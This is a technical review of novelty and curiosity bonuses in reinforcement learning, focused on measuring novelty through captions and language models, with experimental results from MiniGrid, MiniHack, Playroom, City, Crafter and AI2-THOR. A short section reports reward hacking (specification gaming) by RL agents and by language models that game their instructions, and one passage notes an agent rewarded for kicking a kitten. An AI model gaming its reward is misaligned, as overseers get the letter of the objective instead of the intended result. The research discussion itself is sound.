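# Exploration bonuses measured in language, and the states and behaviours they leave unnamed

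## How agents are paid for novelty, and what changes when novelty is measured in words

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error in an environment such as a video game or a simulated house. At each step, the agent observes all or part of the environment's state (where everything is, what the agent holds, which doors are open) and takes an action, and the environment moves to its next state. The agent's policy is the rule that maps observations to actions. A designer writes a function that returns a number at each step, the task reward, often called extrinsic reward in the literature. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total task reward.

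This works well when rewards are frequent but badly when they are sparse. The standard example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game of keys, traps and enemies. Even under optimal play, hundreds of steps separate its rewards (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018, *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*). An agent that presses buttons at random may never score, and if every reward is zero, the training algorithm can't tell which actions were better.

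The usual remedy is to pay the agent for something else in the meantime. Designers add a novelty bonus, extra reward for reaching what the agent has rarely or never met, so that training maximises a sum. In the form that Hou, An and Du (2025) give in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*:

total reward = task reward + β × bonus

The designer sets the weight β. The bonus is a kind of intrinsic reward, which is computed from the agent's own experience rather than from success at the task.

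A policy that maximises this sum need not maximise the task reward. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that extra reward is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged only if it is a discounted difference in some "potential" between one state and the next. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) note in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* that two widely used novelty bonuses lack that form. In one game they tested, the agent must find an invisible path, and every wrong step sends it back. When wrong steps also carried a small penalty, the success rate of all six network designs fell to zero, and adding a bonus raised one of them, RetNet, to 0.55. But when the task already rewarded each bit of progress along the path, the same bonus lowered the success rate of another design, the GRU, from 0.31 to 0.18. The choice of what counts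 as novel can therefore affect what the agent ends up doing as well as how fast it learns.

### Counting states, and what replaces counting

The simplest bonus counts visits. If N(s) is the number of times the agent has been in state s, the bonus is

b(s) = 1/√N(s)

The bonus is 1 on the first visit to s, ½ on the fourth and 1/10 on the hundredth. It uses a square root because the error of an average over N samples shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so the bonus roughly tracks how much the agent still has to learn about s. According to *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), when there are few enough states to list, this bonus near-optimally balances exploring with using what the agent already knows.

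Most interesting environments have far too many states to list. If a difference of one pixel makes a new state, nearly every count stays at one and the bonus is the same almost everywhere. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) introduced a substitute, the pseudo-count. A statistical model assigns a probability to each observation, and the pseudo-count is calculated from how much that probability changes after the model trains on the observation again. A state the agent has never visited can then have a count above zero because it resembles states the agent has visited.

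Random network distillation, or RND, is the other common substitute, and it comes up often in work on language. It goes like this:

1. Take a neural network with random weights and freeze it. Given any screen, it outputs a list of numbers. The numbers mean nothing, but the same screen always yields the same ones.
2. Train a second network, on the screens the agent actually meets, to predict the first network's output.
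3. Pay the agent the second network's squared error on the current screen.

The method relies on neural networks predicting better on inputs similar to those they have trained on. Burda and colleagues checked this on images of handwritten digits. They trained the predictor on many zeros and a varying number of examples of another digit, and its error on new examples of that digit fell as the number of training examples rose. In Montezuma's Revenge, their best agent often found 22 of the first level's 24 rooms. Agents with the bonus but no task reward found more than half.

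RND's error shrinks with repeated visits, but it is not a count. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) points out that the rate of shrinkage is not well defined, because it depends on how the predictor learns. The count formula is easier to reason with, and most of the arguments about language can be stated in terms of it.

### New this time, or new ever

Training usually consists of many episodes, each a fresh play-through. Lifetime novelty (also called global novelty) compares a state with every state the agent has encountered so far in training. Episodic novelty compares it only with states from the current episode.

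Whether novelty is counted over an agent's lifetime or within each episode can decide whether the agent learns anything. *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu, 2023) compared the two kinds of bonus in MiniHack, a set of small grid-based tasks built on the dungeon game NetHack. In one task, the agent crosses a series of rooms with lava for walls, and the bonus depends on its coordinates. When the map never changed, the agent earned an average reward of 0.99 with the lifetime bonus and 0.83 with the episodic one. When every episode had a new map, it earned 0.00 with the lifetime bonus and 0.87 with the episodic one. Visits to a coordinate on early maps had used up the lifetime bonus for that coordinate on every later map, even if something different was there.

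The episodic bonus can fail too. Suppose there are many corridors, only one leads to a reward, and an episode is just long enough to walk down one of them. The episodic bonus is the same for every corridor in every episode, so the agent can keep returning to the same dead end indefinitely. A lifetime bonus shrinks as the agent revisits the first corridor, and the bonus is then larger in the next one. On a MiniHack task of this kind, agents scored 0.96 with the lifetime bonus and 0.10 with the episodic bonus. Henaff and colleagues found that multiplying the two bonuses worked reasonably well on both kinds of task.

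### The noisy television

An agent rewarded for observations it fails to predict can spend the rest of training in front of a television showing random static, because every frame is unpredictable and so earns a reward. This noisy-TV problem began as a thought experiment. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) then implemented it in a simulated maze, where a television changed channel at random whenever the agent took a particular kind of action. Hou and colleagues distinguish that version, where the agent in effect controls the television, from one where the television is already on. They describe robust exploration around such sources of noise as an open problem.

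RND was partly an answer to the noisy-TV problem. The frozen network's output is a fixed function of the screen, so the predictor never has to guess a random outcome. But fresh static is still an image that the predictor has not trained on. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) reports that an RND agent spent roughly two to four times as long in a noisy-TV room as an agent trained by a goal-directed method, and kept going back after it had found the goal.

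Count-based bonuses share this problem with prediction error. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, describe a machine with an alarm that may or may not ever ring. At startup the agent chooses between two modes and cannot switch later. One mode reveals whether the alarm will ring and then leaves the display off. The other never reveals this, but keeps the display showing random digits and colours, generated by a rule known in advance. They prove that with a count-based bonus, over any horizon of 64 steps or more, every policy that maximises the bonus chooses the display, which produces a wider spread of observations even though there is nothing to learn from it.

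### Putting a caption between the state and the bonus

*Semantic Exploration from Language Abstractions and Pretrained Representations* (Tam, Roy and colleagues, 2022) points out that a person walking past the television would probably give every frame of static the same caption, "a TV with no signal". If the bonus depends on the caption, the agent stops receiving it for watching static almost at once.

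The device that makes this possible is a captioner, a function L that takes a state s and returns a description L(s). Mu, Zhong and colleagues (2022) set it out formally in *Improving Intrinsic Exploration with Language Abstractions*, where they call it an annotator. They allow it to return a null description, because not every state needs one. All the states that receive the same caption form a caption group, and the count-based bonus becomes

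b(s) = 1/√N(L(s))

Here N is the number of times the agent has met the caption, summed over every state in the group. Novelty measured this way is language-defined novelty. The agent earns a bonus for moving from one caption group to another, however similar the two states look on the screen. It earns less and less for moving around inside a group, however different the states are, because each visit to one state lowers the bonus for all of them.

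In the lava rooms, Henaff and colleagues kept the lifetime bonus and the endless supply of new maps, the combination that had earned an average reward of 0.00, and changed only what they counted. The average rose to 0.99 when they counted the messages that the game prints, such as "The door opens!", instead of the agent's coordinates. Opening a door is progress on every map, even though the same coordinates mean something different on each one.

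Few working systems use the formula unmodified. Mu and colleagues, whose language-based agents outperformed versions without language on a set of grid games, run RND on the text of the description. They also keep the ordinary state-based bonus, because captions can be too rare to keep the agent moving on their own. Tam and colleagues, who report gains in simulated 3D houses and cities, mostly convert each caption or image into a list of numbers (an embedding) and reward distance from the embeddings already seen in the episode. The formula's logic still applies, but two states count as nearly the same when their embeddings are close together, so the bonus shrinks gradually as a new embedding gets closer to those already seen.

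### Where the words come from

Some environments, such as NetHack and MiniHack, print messages during play, and Mu and colleagues observe that most video games contain some text. These messages are true of the current state, though many are irrelevant to the task. They cover only events for which the game's programmers wrote a message.

In a simulator, a designer can instead write a program that composes captions from the simulator's internal records. Tam and colleagues use one that lists the furniture and objects in view. *CrafterDojo* (2025), a research toolkit for the Minecraft-like game Crafter, includes a caption generator with 15 rules and templates such as "obtain {item}" and "flee from {mob}". It produced about 67 million pairs of video clips and captions, and every caption fits one of the 15 rules.

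Outside a simulator, there are no internal records to generate captions from. Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, suggest using object detectors, captioning models or vision-language models instead, and test a captioner trained on human descriptions. Their method also goes further than counting captions. It gives the caption to a language model, asks for sensible goals, and rewards the agent for reaching them. *World Models with Hints of Large Language Models for Goal Achieving* (2024) trained a captioner on recordings of agents playing, to describe what changed between the images before and after each step. A learned captioner can be wrong as well as incomplete, and a wrong caption gives the agent a bonus for something that did not happen.

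The last source uses no captions while the agent trains. CLIP and similar models learned from enormous numbers of captioned pictures to place an image and its caption close together in a shared embedding space. A designer can keep only the image encoder and measure novelty in its embeddings. Tam and colleagues did this in 3D environments. *Fostering Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning with Pretrained Foundation Models* (Andres, 2024) did it in simple grid worlds, where the pretrained embeddings sometimes worked better than ones the agent built during training. The captions on the original pictures still influence which differences between images the embeddings make large or small.

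### Exploits, and where the views part

An exploit is a way to collect task reward that the designer did not intend. Using one is called specification gaming, or reward hacking, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define in *Specification gaming* as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". For example, Burda and colleagues point out that if game-overs did not cut off the task reward, an agent could collect a reward near the start of the game, die deliberately, and repeat this forever. Language models do this too. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) found that every model they tested gamed its instructions at least some of the time in most of their eight settings.

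A novelty bonus can affect which exploits an agent learns, because it influences where the agent goes, and training can reinforce an exploit only after the agent has stumbled on it.

The arithmetic of caption groups is largely undisputed, but there is disagreement about which states end up in the same group. If captions drop only irrelevant details, such as static on a television, dropping them only helps. If a captioner also drops details that matter to the task, the agent faces unnamed states, which either have no caption or share one with states that differ from them in ways that matter. Henaff and colleagues' explanation of why messages work depends on captions not hiding such differences. It rates each message by the worst state the message can describe, and assumes that for some messages even that state is nearly as good as any in the game. "The door opens!" comes close to meeting this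 assumption in a game about getting through doors. Whether captions in an unfamiliar environment do is an empirical question, and the answer depends heavily on who or what wrote them.

A captioner that misses a lot might still do little harm, because the task reward also guides the agent, its actions are partly random, and many designs keep a state-based bonus alongside the language one. How far these make up for a missing word is a second point of disagreement.

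An agent rewarded for reaching states with new captions might miss many reward exploits, because they occur in unusual states that nobody would think to describe. That could mean the agent behaves better, or only that the flaw in the reward remains until something else finds it. But the exploits worth worrying about might be easy to describe, in which case rewarding new captions would lead the agent to them sooner.

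## The case for measuring novelty by captions

The main case for language-defined novelty comes from two concurrent studies in 2022, one by Mu and colleagues and the other by Tam and colleagues. Both groups object that raw states differ in countless ways, most of which don't matter. Mu and colleagues imagine an agent that starts in the kitchen of a large house and has to make an omelette. A bonus for new states leads it to visit every room, when it would do better to stay in the kitchen and try the stove. If it finds a second kitchen with appliances of another colour, it earns the bonus again, although that kitchen offers nothing the first didn't. In a 3D world, the agent can earn the bonus without leaving the room, because every new angle on the same furniture is a new image.

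So a bonus needs some way to determine which differences between states count. Tam and colleagues point out that this is circular, because an agent has to explore to learn which states to treat alike, and has to know this already to explore well. Their solution is to use human language to decide which states are alike. Speakers use similar words for situations that work in similar ways, however different they look, and they tend to leave out details that would only distract the listener.

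Tam and colleagues also adopt two requirements from earlier work on curiosity. A description of the state should be compact (it drops irrelevant information) and sufficient (it keeps whatever the agent needs). Captions are clearly compact, but it is much harder to tell whether they are sufficient, and the evidence from 2022 covers only the tasks that the two groups chose.

### L-NovelD: a second bonus for new messages

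Mu and colleagues extended two existing exploration methods, so that they could compare each one with and without language. The first is NovelD, which pays an agent for crossing from familiar states into unfamiliar ones. If e(s) is the prediction error of random network distillation on state s, the bonus at step t is

NovelD(states) = max(e(sₜ) − α × e(sₜ₋₁), 0) × first(sₜ)

The subtraction compares the novelty of the new state with that of the one before it. With α = 1, the setting for MiniGrid (a set of simple grid worlds), the agent gets a bonus only if the new state is more novel than the last. With α = 0.5, the setting for MiniHack, the new state only has to be more than half as novel. Taking the maximum with zero keeps the bonus from going negative when the agent returns to a familiar area. The last factor, first(sₜ), is 1 if the agent is on this square for the first time in the episode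 and 0 otherwise, which stops it from collecting the bonus repeatedly by stepping back and forth.

L-NovelD computes the same quantity a second time, on captions, and adds it:

bonus = NovelD(states) + λ × NovelD(captions)

The caption term has its own predictor network, which reads the text, and its own test for whether the caption is new this episode. Mu and colleagues used separate predictors for state and caption, rather than one for both, so that a designer can set the balance with λ. Their best values were 0.5 in MiniGrid and 30 or 50 in MiniHack, so the designer has to tune λ for each environment. A λ of 50 doesn't mean that captions counted fifty times as much as states, because the two errors come from different networks. Malegaonkar and colleagues note that NovelD is one of the bonuses that may change which policy is best, and L-NovelD inherits this problem.

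### L-AMIGo: a teacher that sets goals in words

The second method, AMIGo, trains two networks together. A teacher proposes goals, and a student tries to reach them. In the original version, a goal is a pair of coordinates on the map. In L-AMIGo it is a caption:

1. The teacher keeps a list of every caption that has come up so far. It doesn't know the full list in advance.
2. At the start of an episode, and again whenever the student completes a goal, the teacher picks a caption from the list.
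3. The student earns a bonus of 1 for reaching a state with exactly that caption.
4. The teacher earns +0.7 if the student needed more than a threshold number of steps, and −0.3 if the student was quicker or never got there. The teacher also receives the task reward when the student collects it.
5. Each time the student completes ten goals in a row, the threshold rises by one step. In MiniGrid it starts at 7 and can reach 100.

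The teacher's best strategy is therefore to propose goals that are hard but possible, and the threshold for what counts as hard keeps rising. In the second step, the teacher chooses a caption by multiplying two estimates. A policy network scores how good each caption would be as a goal from the current state, and a grounding network estimates whether the student can achieve it, since "go to the red door" is useless on a map with no red door. The grounding network learns by predicting, from the start of an episode, which caption will come up first. When Mu and colleagues removed it, results stayed the same in MiniHack but became somewhat worse and much less stable in MiniGrid, where door colours change from map to map.

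Strictly speaking, L-AMIGo rewards difficulty, not novelty, but it depends more heavily on captions than L-NovelD does. The teacher can choose goals only from its list of captions, so a state without a caption can never be a goal, and L-AMIGo has no state-based bonus to compensate.

### Results on thirteen tasks

Mu and colleagues ran every method five times on each of 13 tasks, six in MiniGrid and seven in MiniHack. In the MiniGrid tasks, the agent must find a key in another room or inside a box, then fetch a ball from behind a locked door. A program writes the captions from a set of 652 possible messages, built from "go to", "open", "pick up" and "put next to", and issues one whenever the agent completes the action. Each task needs only 6 to 12 of them. The MiniHack captions are the game's own messages, which are messier. In the tasks where the agent must find a magic wand and kill a minotaur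 with it, agents met around 60 messages and needed 5 to 10. Many of the others are trivial, such as "That is a silly thing to zap".

The scores below are interquartile means, which average the middle half of the runs. A perfect agent would score close to 1.

| | AMIGo | L-AMIGo | NovelD | L-NovelD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 tasks | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.76 |
| MiniGrid | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.89 |
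| MiniGrid, when every agent can also read the messages | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| MiniHack | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.65 |
| Wand task, hard version | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.75 |

Mu and colleagues report overall gains of 47% for L-AMIGo and 85% for L-NovelD. The results on three sizes of the same locked-door task best support their explanation. NovelD scored 0.88 on the smallest, 0.07 on the middle one and 0.00 on the largest, while L-NovelD scored 0.90, 0.89 and 0.88. A larger map has many more states but hardly any more messages, so a bonus for messages doesn't get diluted. AMIGo doesn't fit the pattern so well, since it reached 0.92 on the largest map without any language.

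Language didn't help everywhere. Mu and colleagues say that AMIGo beat L-AMIGo on the easier version of the wand task, where the minotaur is asleep in a narrow corridor. Both ended with a score of 1.00, but L-AMIGo's runs were less consistent. On the hardest task, four rooms of monsters with lava walls, no method scored above 0.01. The results also come from only five runs, and the 95% interval around L-AMIGo's 0.85 on the hard wand task stretches from 0.00 to 0.90.

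The third row of the table, which comes from an appendix, shows that a good part of the original advantage came from information the ordinary agents could have used but weren't given. In the main MiniGrid runs, the messages affected the bonus or the goals, but the agents didn't receive them in their observations. When Mu and colleagues let every agent read the messages, AMIGo's MiniGrid score rose from 0.62 to 0.88, almost level with L-AMIGo, and the overall gains shrank to 23% and 46%. L-AMIGo still learned faster or more steadily, and NovelD still scored only 0.01 on the largest locked-door map, against 0.89 for L-NovelD.

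Mu and colleagues tested a flat reward for every message, new or old, and agents given it did worse than agents with no bonus. They found the easiest message to trigger, typically by walking into the nearest wall, and kept triggering it. Rewarding new messages but not new states also worked less well than full L-NovelD in both sets of games, which supports Mu and colleagues' reason for keeping the state bonus.

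All of these tasks favour captions because the messages already describe what the agent has to do. "Pick up the ball" is the job in every MiniGrid task, and it is also one of the 652 messages. In the largest part of one training run that Mu and colleagues chart, the L-AMIGo teacher moved from opening any door, to opening doors of particular colours, to picking up the key, and finally to picking up the ball. The messages covered all of these goals from the start. In MiniHack, the researchers also edited the messages by hand. They replaced every number with one symbol, so that two flint stones and three flint stones share a caption. They also removed randomly generated names and capped the number of different messages at 100 per environment. These choices are sensible, but they required the researchers to decide which differences matter, and language was meant to solve that problem.

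### Is it the words, or only the grouping?

A caption puts a state into a group, and its wording relates that group to others, so that "go to the red door" resembles "go to the yellow door". Mu and colleagues separated these two functions by replacing every caption with an arbitrary number, which left the groups unchanged but removed the wording.

With numbers instead of words, L-NovelD did about as well, but L-AMIGo's score fell from 0.84 to about 0.64. Mu and colleagues conclude that the main benefit of language in these tasks is to group states. That is right for L-NovelD but not for L-AMIGo. In their own results, grouping alone raises L-AMIGo's score by about 0.07 over AMIGo, and the wording adds another 0.20. The difference makes sense because a novelty bonus depends only on whether a caption has appeared before, while L-AMIGo's student has to act on its goal, and an agent that can already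 go to the yellow door has a head start on learning to go to the red one.

A novelty bonus of this kind therefore doesn't need language. Anything that sorted the states into the same groups would work equally well. But would any coarse grouping work, or do the groups have to be meaningful?

Tam and colleagues answered this with a control experiment in Playroom, a randomly generated house full of toys and furniture. The captioning program produces lines such as "You are holding a helicopter. You can see a bed." The agent must lift an object, put an object on a bed or tray, or find a teddy bear or rubber duck in a house of three to five rooms.

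The first experiments showed that the coarseness of captions helps exploration. Random network distillation on captions learned to lift objects 33% faster than the usual version on images, and it had solved the second task by the time the image version began to learn it.

For the control they used a method called language distillation. A network looks at the image and tries to produce the program's caption, and the agent earns

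bonus = −log p(caption | image)

where p is the probability that the network gave to the correct caption. The bonus is high when the network hasn't yet learned to describe what the agent is looking at. The control keeps this machinery and scrambles the captions in the following way:

1. A frozen random network turns each image into a single number.
2. The researchers cut the range of numbers into intervals and assign one caption to each.
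3. They size the intervals so that each caption comes up as often as it did for an agent trained on the true captions.

The scrambled version is therefore just as coarse, with the same captions in the same proportions, but a caption about a bed may now cover images with no bed in them. It still beat ordinary random network distillation on the lifting task, but it failed on the other two tasks, where language distillation with the true captions succeeded.

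This is the best evidence from either group that the content of the groupings matters, not just their size. However, the comparison is a weak one, because the scrambled groupings collect images for which a random network happens to give similar outputs, and few people would have expected those to be useful. The experiment also doesn't test whether human descriptions are better than some other meaningful way of grouping, and the program that wrote the captions was listing the same objects that the tasks were about.

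### Image embeddings shaped by captions

Tam and colleagues tested one other meaningful grouping. Their bonus for distance from the embeddings already seen in the episode comes from an exploration method called Never Give Up (NGU). NGU usually takes its embedding from a network that predicts which action the agent took between two successive images. This embedding tends to keep what the agent can affect and drop the rest, so it selects for a kind of relevance without using language.

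Lang-NGU replaces that embedding with a frozen language model's embedding of the program's caption. LSE-NGU (for "language-supervised embeddings") uses the image encoder from CLIP or a similar model called ALM, so it needs no captions during training. The agent's policy doesn't take the captions or these embeddings as input. They are used only to compute the bonus, so the finished agent can work without them.

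Both versions needed less experience than ordinary NGU to learn the Playroom tasks. Tam and colleagues put the improvement at 50–70% for lifting and placing objects, and 18–38% for finding the bear or the duck. Nearly all the language-based agents learned to look at objects and hold them within 40,000 training updates, while the ordinary agent needed at least 60,000 to do so as often. LSE-NGU did about as well as Lang-NGU, which matters in practice because there is no program to write perfect captions outside a simulator.

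In one control, an image network of similar size, trained to label single objects in ImageNet, helped with lifting and placing but made the search task harder. So pretraining on pictures isn't enough by itself, and captions, which often mention several things at once, seem to add something. In another control, freezing the ordinary NGU embedding after training brought no improvement, so the gain doesn't come from keeping the embedding fixed.

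### City: more places visited, with no words for places

The result most relevant to what captions leave out comes from the other environment, City, a simulated urban area 270 metres square that the program rearranges for every episode. For 11,250 steps, the agent's only reward is its exploration bonus. Tam and colleagues divided the map into 1,024 squares, not all of them reachable, and counted how many the agent visited.

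The captions in City mostly describe what is directly in front of the agent, for example "You are looking at a fire hydrant in a park." They don't identify which park it is. If agents explored only what captions distinguish, one might expect them to neglect location.

| What the bonus compares | Squares visited per episode |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random actions) | 60 |
| Ordinary NGU embedding | 83 |
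| ImageNet embedding | 111 |
| Image embeddings from CLIP or ALM | 153–162 |
| Embeddings of the captions | 225–241 |
| The agent's coordinates | 346 |
| The square the agent is in | 539 |

The caption-based agents visited nearly three times as many squares as ordinary NGU, and the agents with caption-shaped image embeddings visited nearly twice as many. This is probably because new sights are spread out over the map. An agent earns little for looking at the same hydrant again, and the easiest way to find a different caption is to walk on, so seeking new captions also makes it cover more ground.

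An agent can thoroughly explore a difference that captions don't name if that difference goes along with one they do name. This is a real objection to any simple argument that agents ignore whatever captions fail to distinguish. The objection applies only as long as the two differences go together. Location and scenery are closely linked in a city, but a cupboard can look the same whether or not the agent has locked it.

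City is also a poor place to look for missed behaviour. The agent's eight actions are all ways of moving or looking, so it can't do anything odd that a caption might overlook. A count of squares also doesn't show which squares the agents skipped, and those may well have been the ones that look like somewhere else. The bottom two rows of the table show how much coverage improves when the agent is given its location. An agent that received its coordinates directly covered about 1.4 times as many squares as the best caption-based agent, and one that received its square covered more than twice as many. Those two had an unfair advantage, because their bonus rewarded very nearly what the researchers were measuring. But they show that a designer who knows which difference matters can do much better by measuring it than by using captions.

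### What later work has built on

Later systems use the same ideas, usually with something added. *GameBoyWorlds* (2026), a testbed made of Game Boy games, has a curiosity agent with the same two-part bonus as L-NovelD. According to the paper, a new line of dialogue in a familiar text box changes so little of the screen that a visual bonus treats it as a near-duplicate, even though the line may explain how the game works. This is the reverse of the noisy-television problem, because a tiny change in the image carries a large change in meaning. The agent therefore also receives a weighted bonus for new text.

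Robotics researchers have mostly moved from sentences to lists of named things. *Curriculum-Based Multi-Tier Semantic Exploration via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards an agent for each class of object that a detector recognises for the first time in the episode, up to a cap, alongside a geometric reward. *Imagine, Verify, Execute* (2025) measures the novelty of a scene graph, which records the objects in view and how they relate, and reports more varied exploration on real and simulated tabletops than with standard novelty bonuses. It criticises those bonuses for drawing agents towards what merely looks new, the same criticism made in 2022. In *What You Think is What You See* (2026), the agent is itself a vision-language model. It writes a prediction of what it will see next and receives a bonus for the mismatch between its internal representations of that prediction and of the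 image that follows. Language distillation also rewarded failed predictions, but its network was trying to describe an image it had already been given.

Direct tests of the 2022 claims have given less support to using language alone. Henaff, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses*, kept NovelD's state term but changed its last factor, so that the agent earned a bonus only when the game's message was new in that episode. This agent did very well on seven MiniHack tasks that require a skill. To use a freezing wand, for example, the agent has to find it, pick it up and choose to zap it, and each correct step produces a new message. The same agent did poorly on nine navigation tasks. The factor multiplies the whole bonus, so an agent that walked somewhere new earned nothing unless the game also printed a new message. L-NovelD adds its state and language terms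 instead, so the agent can still earn a state bonus when the game prints no message.

Results also depend on whether the agent counts messages over its whole lifetime or within each episode. In the lava rooms, Henaff and colleagues later had near-perfect results with a lifetime count, while an episodic count of the same messages averaged only 0.59. On a second task, where the agent must use a key to open a door, the lifetime count scored 0.97 and the episodic one 0.89. With a lifetime count, the bonus for a message like "It's a wall" fades permanently, whereas an episodic count renews it every episode.

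Frozen embeddings shaped by captions have a mixed record outside realistic 3D scenes. When Andres compared CLIP's image embeddings with ones that the agent learned as it trained, only the agent using CLIP learned the largest connected-rooms task, and only with the whole map in view. On a small version of the locked-door task, which has a greater variety of objects, the agent needed 2.07 million steps with the learned embeddings and 5.13 million with CLIP's. Andres suggests that CLIP's embeddings, which can't change during training, may fail to capture the variations that matter there. The CLIP bonus also relied on a count of how often the agent had made the same observation in the episode. Without that count, the steps needed on the smallest connected-rooms task rose from 0.58 million to 14.92 million. This agrees with what Mu and colleagues found when they removed the state bonus from L-NovelD.

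### Limits that the authors state

Tam and colleagues expect their method to perform poorly where vision-language models do. The models of 2022 handled scenes with many objects poorly, which may be why the gains on the search task were smaller. Environments such as Atari games also look little like the photographs that the models learned from. Tam and colleagues note that their program's captions are less varied than a person's would be, and suggest comparing captions with different levels of detail. They didn't run that comparison, so their results don't show how much a caption can omit before exploration gets worse.

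Mu and colleagues list their dependence on perfect captions as their first limitation, and suggest trying a learned captioner in place of the built-in messages. Open-ended language is also difficult for L-AMIGo because the student must match a goal word for word. "Go to the door", "approach the door" and "arrive at the door" would be three separate goals, and in the full game of NetHack the list of goals would grow without end.

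They also advise caution when the messages are unrelated to the task or describe harmful behaviour. A novelty bonus rewards any new message, whatever it describes. One agent's message log from their monster-filled rooms includes "as you kick the door, it crashes open!", which describes a necessary step, and "you kick the kitten." L-NovelD cannot detect that the second is less worth finding.

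## The case for letting a language model say what is interesting

A bonus for new captions rewards all new captions equally, so an agent can keep earning it without learning anything useful. Du and colleagues give the example of an agent that tries every possible arrangement of the furniture in a house. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) raise the same concern in *OMNI* about an agent that endlessly rearranges silverware. A better captioner wouldn't help, because the captions are accurate and the arrangements are different.

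Both groups conclude that novelty is endless and most of it is worthless, so an agent needs some way to choose which new things to pursue. Zhang and colleagues argue that nobody can write a formula for this choice. They cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. For example, an agent rewarded for doing different things may produce many trivial variations. They propose using a language model to choose instead, and call it a model of interestingness. People often write about what they find interesting or boring, so a model trained on their writing may have learned the distinction without anyone defining it.

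### How OMNI chooses what to practise

OMNI doesn't pay a novelty bonus. It gives the agent a task, such as "collect wood", and the agent earns a reward for completing it. OMNI's role is to decide which tasks the agent practises, from a list that may contain more than a thousand. It works like this:

1. At regular intervals, test the agent on every task and record its success rate, adjusted for how often random actions would succeed.
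2. Keep two running averages of each success rate, one slower to change than the other. A gap between them means that the agent is getting better or worse at the task.
3. Rescale both averages with f(p) = 0.9p / (p + 0.1(1 − 2p)) and take the absolute difference. This is the learning progress on the task, and tasks with more of it get more practice.
4. Label the task with the highest success rate "interesting". Ask the language model which of the other tasks are boring by comparison. Then take the best remaining task and repeat, until every task has a label.
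5. Multiply the sampling weight of each boring task by 0.001.

The rescaling gives most weight to early successes. If the slow average is 0 and the fast average is 10%, learning progress is 0.5, but if they are 50% and 60%, it is only about 0.03. Because learning progress is the absolute difference between the rescaled averages, the agent also returns to tasks it is forgetting.

Learning progress alone filters out tasks that are impossible or already mastered, since the success rate on them isn't changing. It can't filter out tasks such as "collect 2 wood" and "collect 3 wood", because the agent is improving at all of them. The language model is there to remove these. If 15 interesting tasks and 90 boring ones all showed equal learning progress, 86% of the agent's practice would go to boring tasks without the language model, compared with 0.6% with it.

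### Results in three environments

Zhang and colleagues ran their first experiment in a version of Crafter without the survival elements. It included interesting tasks, boring tasks that were numerical repeats of the interesting ones, and 1,023 tasks that they assumed the agent would always fail. The second environment was BabyAI, a grid world with 1,364 tasks, each a sequence of up to five instructions such as "pick up" and "open door". GPT-3 judged the tasks in Crafter, and GPT-4 judged those in BabyAI.

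The third environment was AI2-THOR, a simulated kitchen with infinitely many possible tasks. GPT-4 also invented the tasks there and wrote the code that checks whether the agent has completed them. Zhang and colleagues compared OMNI with choosing tasks at random and with choosing them by learning progress alone. The table gives the median of ten runs. A task counts as learned at a success rate of 20% in the first two environments and 60% in the kitchen.

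| | Random tasks | Learning progress only | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, interesting tasks learned (of 15) | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| Crafter, interesting and boring tasks learned (of 105) | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| Crafter, average success on interesting tasks | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| BabyAI, tasks learned (of 1,364) | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR, tasks learned | 0 | 2 | 13 |

OMNI's agents rarely practised the boring tasks in Crafter, but they learned more of them than agents that did practise them. An agent that can reliably collect wood can presumably collect it three times. So ignoring a task does little harm if it closely resembles one the agent practises.

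Zhang and colleagues also replaced the language model with an oracle, which sorted the tasks correctly by the researchers' own standard. OMNI did almost as well as the oracle in both Crafter and BabyAI. The researchers take this as a sign that language models have absorbed what people find interesting.

The prompts suggest a more modest reading, because the researchers used them to tell the models what counts as boring. The Crafter prompt contains three worked examples. In the first, the agent can already collect wood, and the example labels collecting one, two or three pieces of wood as not interesting and every other task as interesting. The BabyAI examples state outright that recombinations of mastered tasks are not interesting. Applying this guidance to a long list of tasks is useful, but it doesn't require human taste.

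OMNI also beat the alternatives when the boring tasks in Crafter were combinations of other tasks or synonyms for them, such as "gather wood" for "collect wood". Synonyms were a problem for L-AMIGo, but language models should be good at recognising them.

In the kitchen, the prompt contained no examples, so GPT-4 relied more on its own judgement. But the prompt called for tasks that were learnable as well as interesting, and GPT-4 proposed simple ones such as picking up a knife. The two alternatives drew on randomly generated tasks, such as breaking an egg, then putting a potato in the sink and slicing the bread. Most of these were too hard. Much of the gap between 13 tasks and 2 may therefore come from GPT-4's ability to judge which tasks are feasible.

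Zhang and colleagues expect Goodhart's law to apply to their method too. If a system trains a task generator to score well on the model of interestingness, the model may stop being a good measure of what is interesting. They suggest correcting it with human feedback.

### Captions that earn nothing

Du and colleagues' method, ELLM, uses a language model to decide which behaviour receives a bonus. In Crafter, they gave the language model Codex a description of what the agent could see and a list of verbs, and asked it to suggest goals. After each action, a captioner described what the agent had done, and a second language model turned the caption and each suggested goal into embeddings. If the caption was similar enough to a goal, the agent received a bonus equal to the similarity, but only once per goal in each episode. With no task reward, ELLM's agents unlocked about six of the game's achievements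 per episode. Agents trained with any of three novelty bonuses unlocked fewer than three. One of those bonuses was close to pure caption novelty, since it rewarded anything that could be expressed in the game's captions, including trying to drink a tree. The researchers had added many such nonsensical actions to the game, which made the contrast larger.

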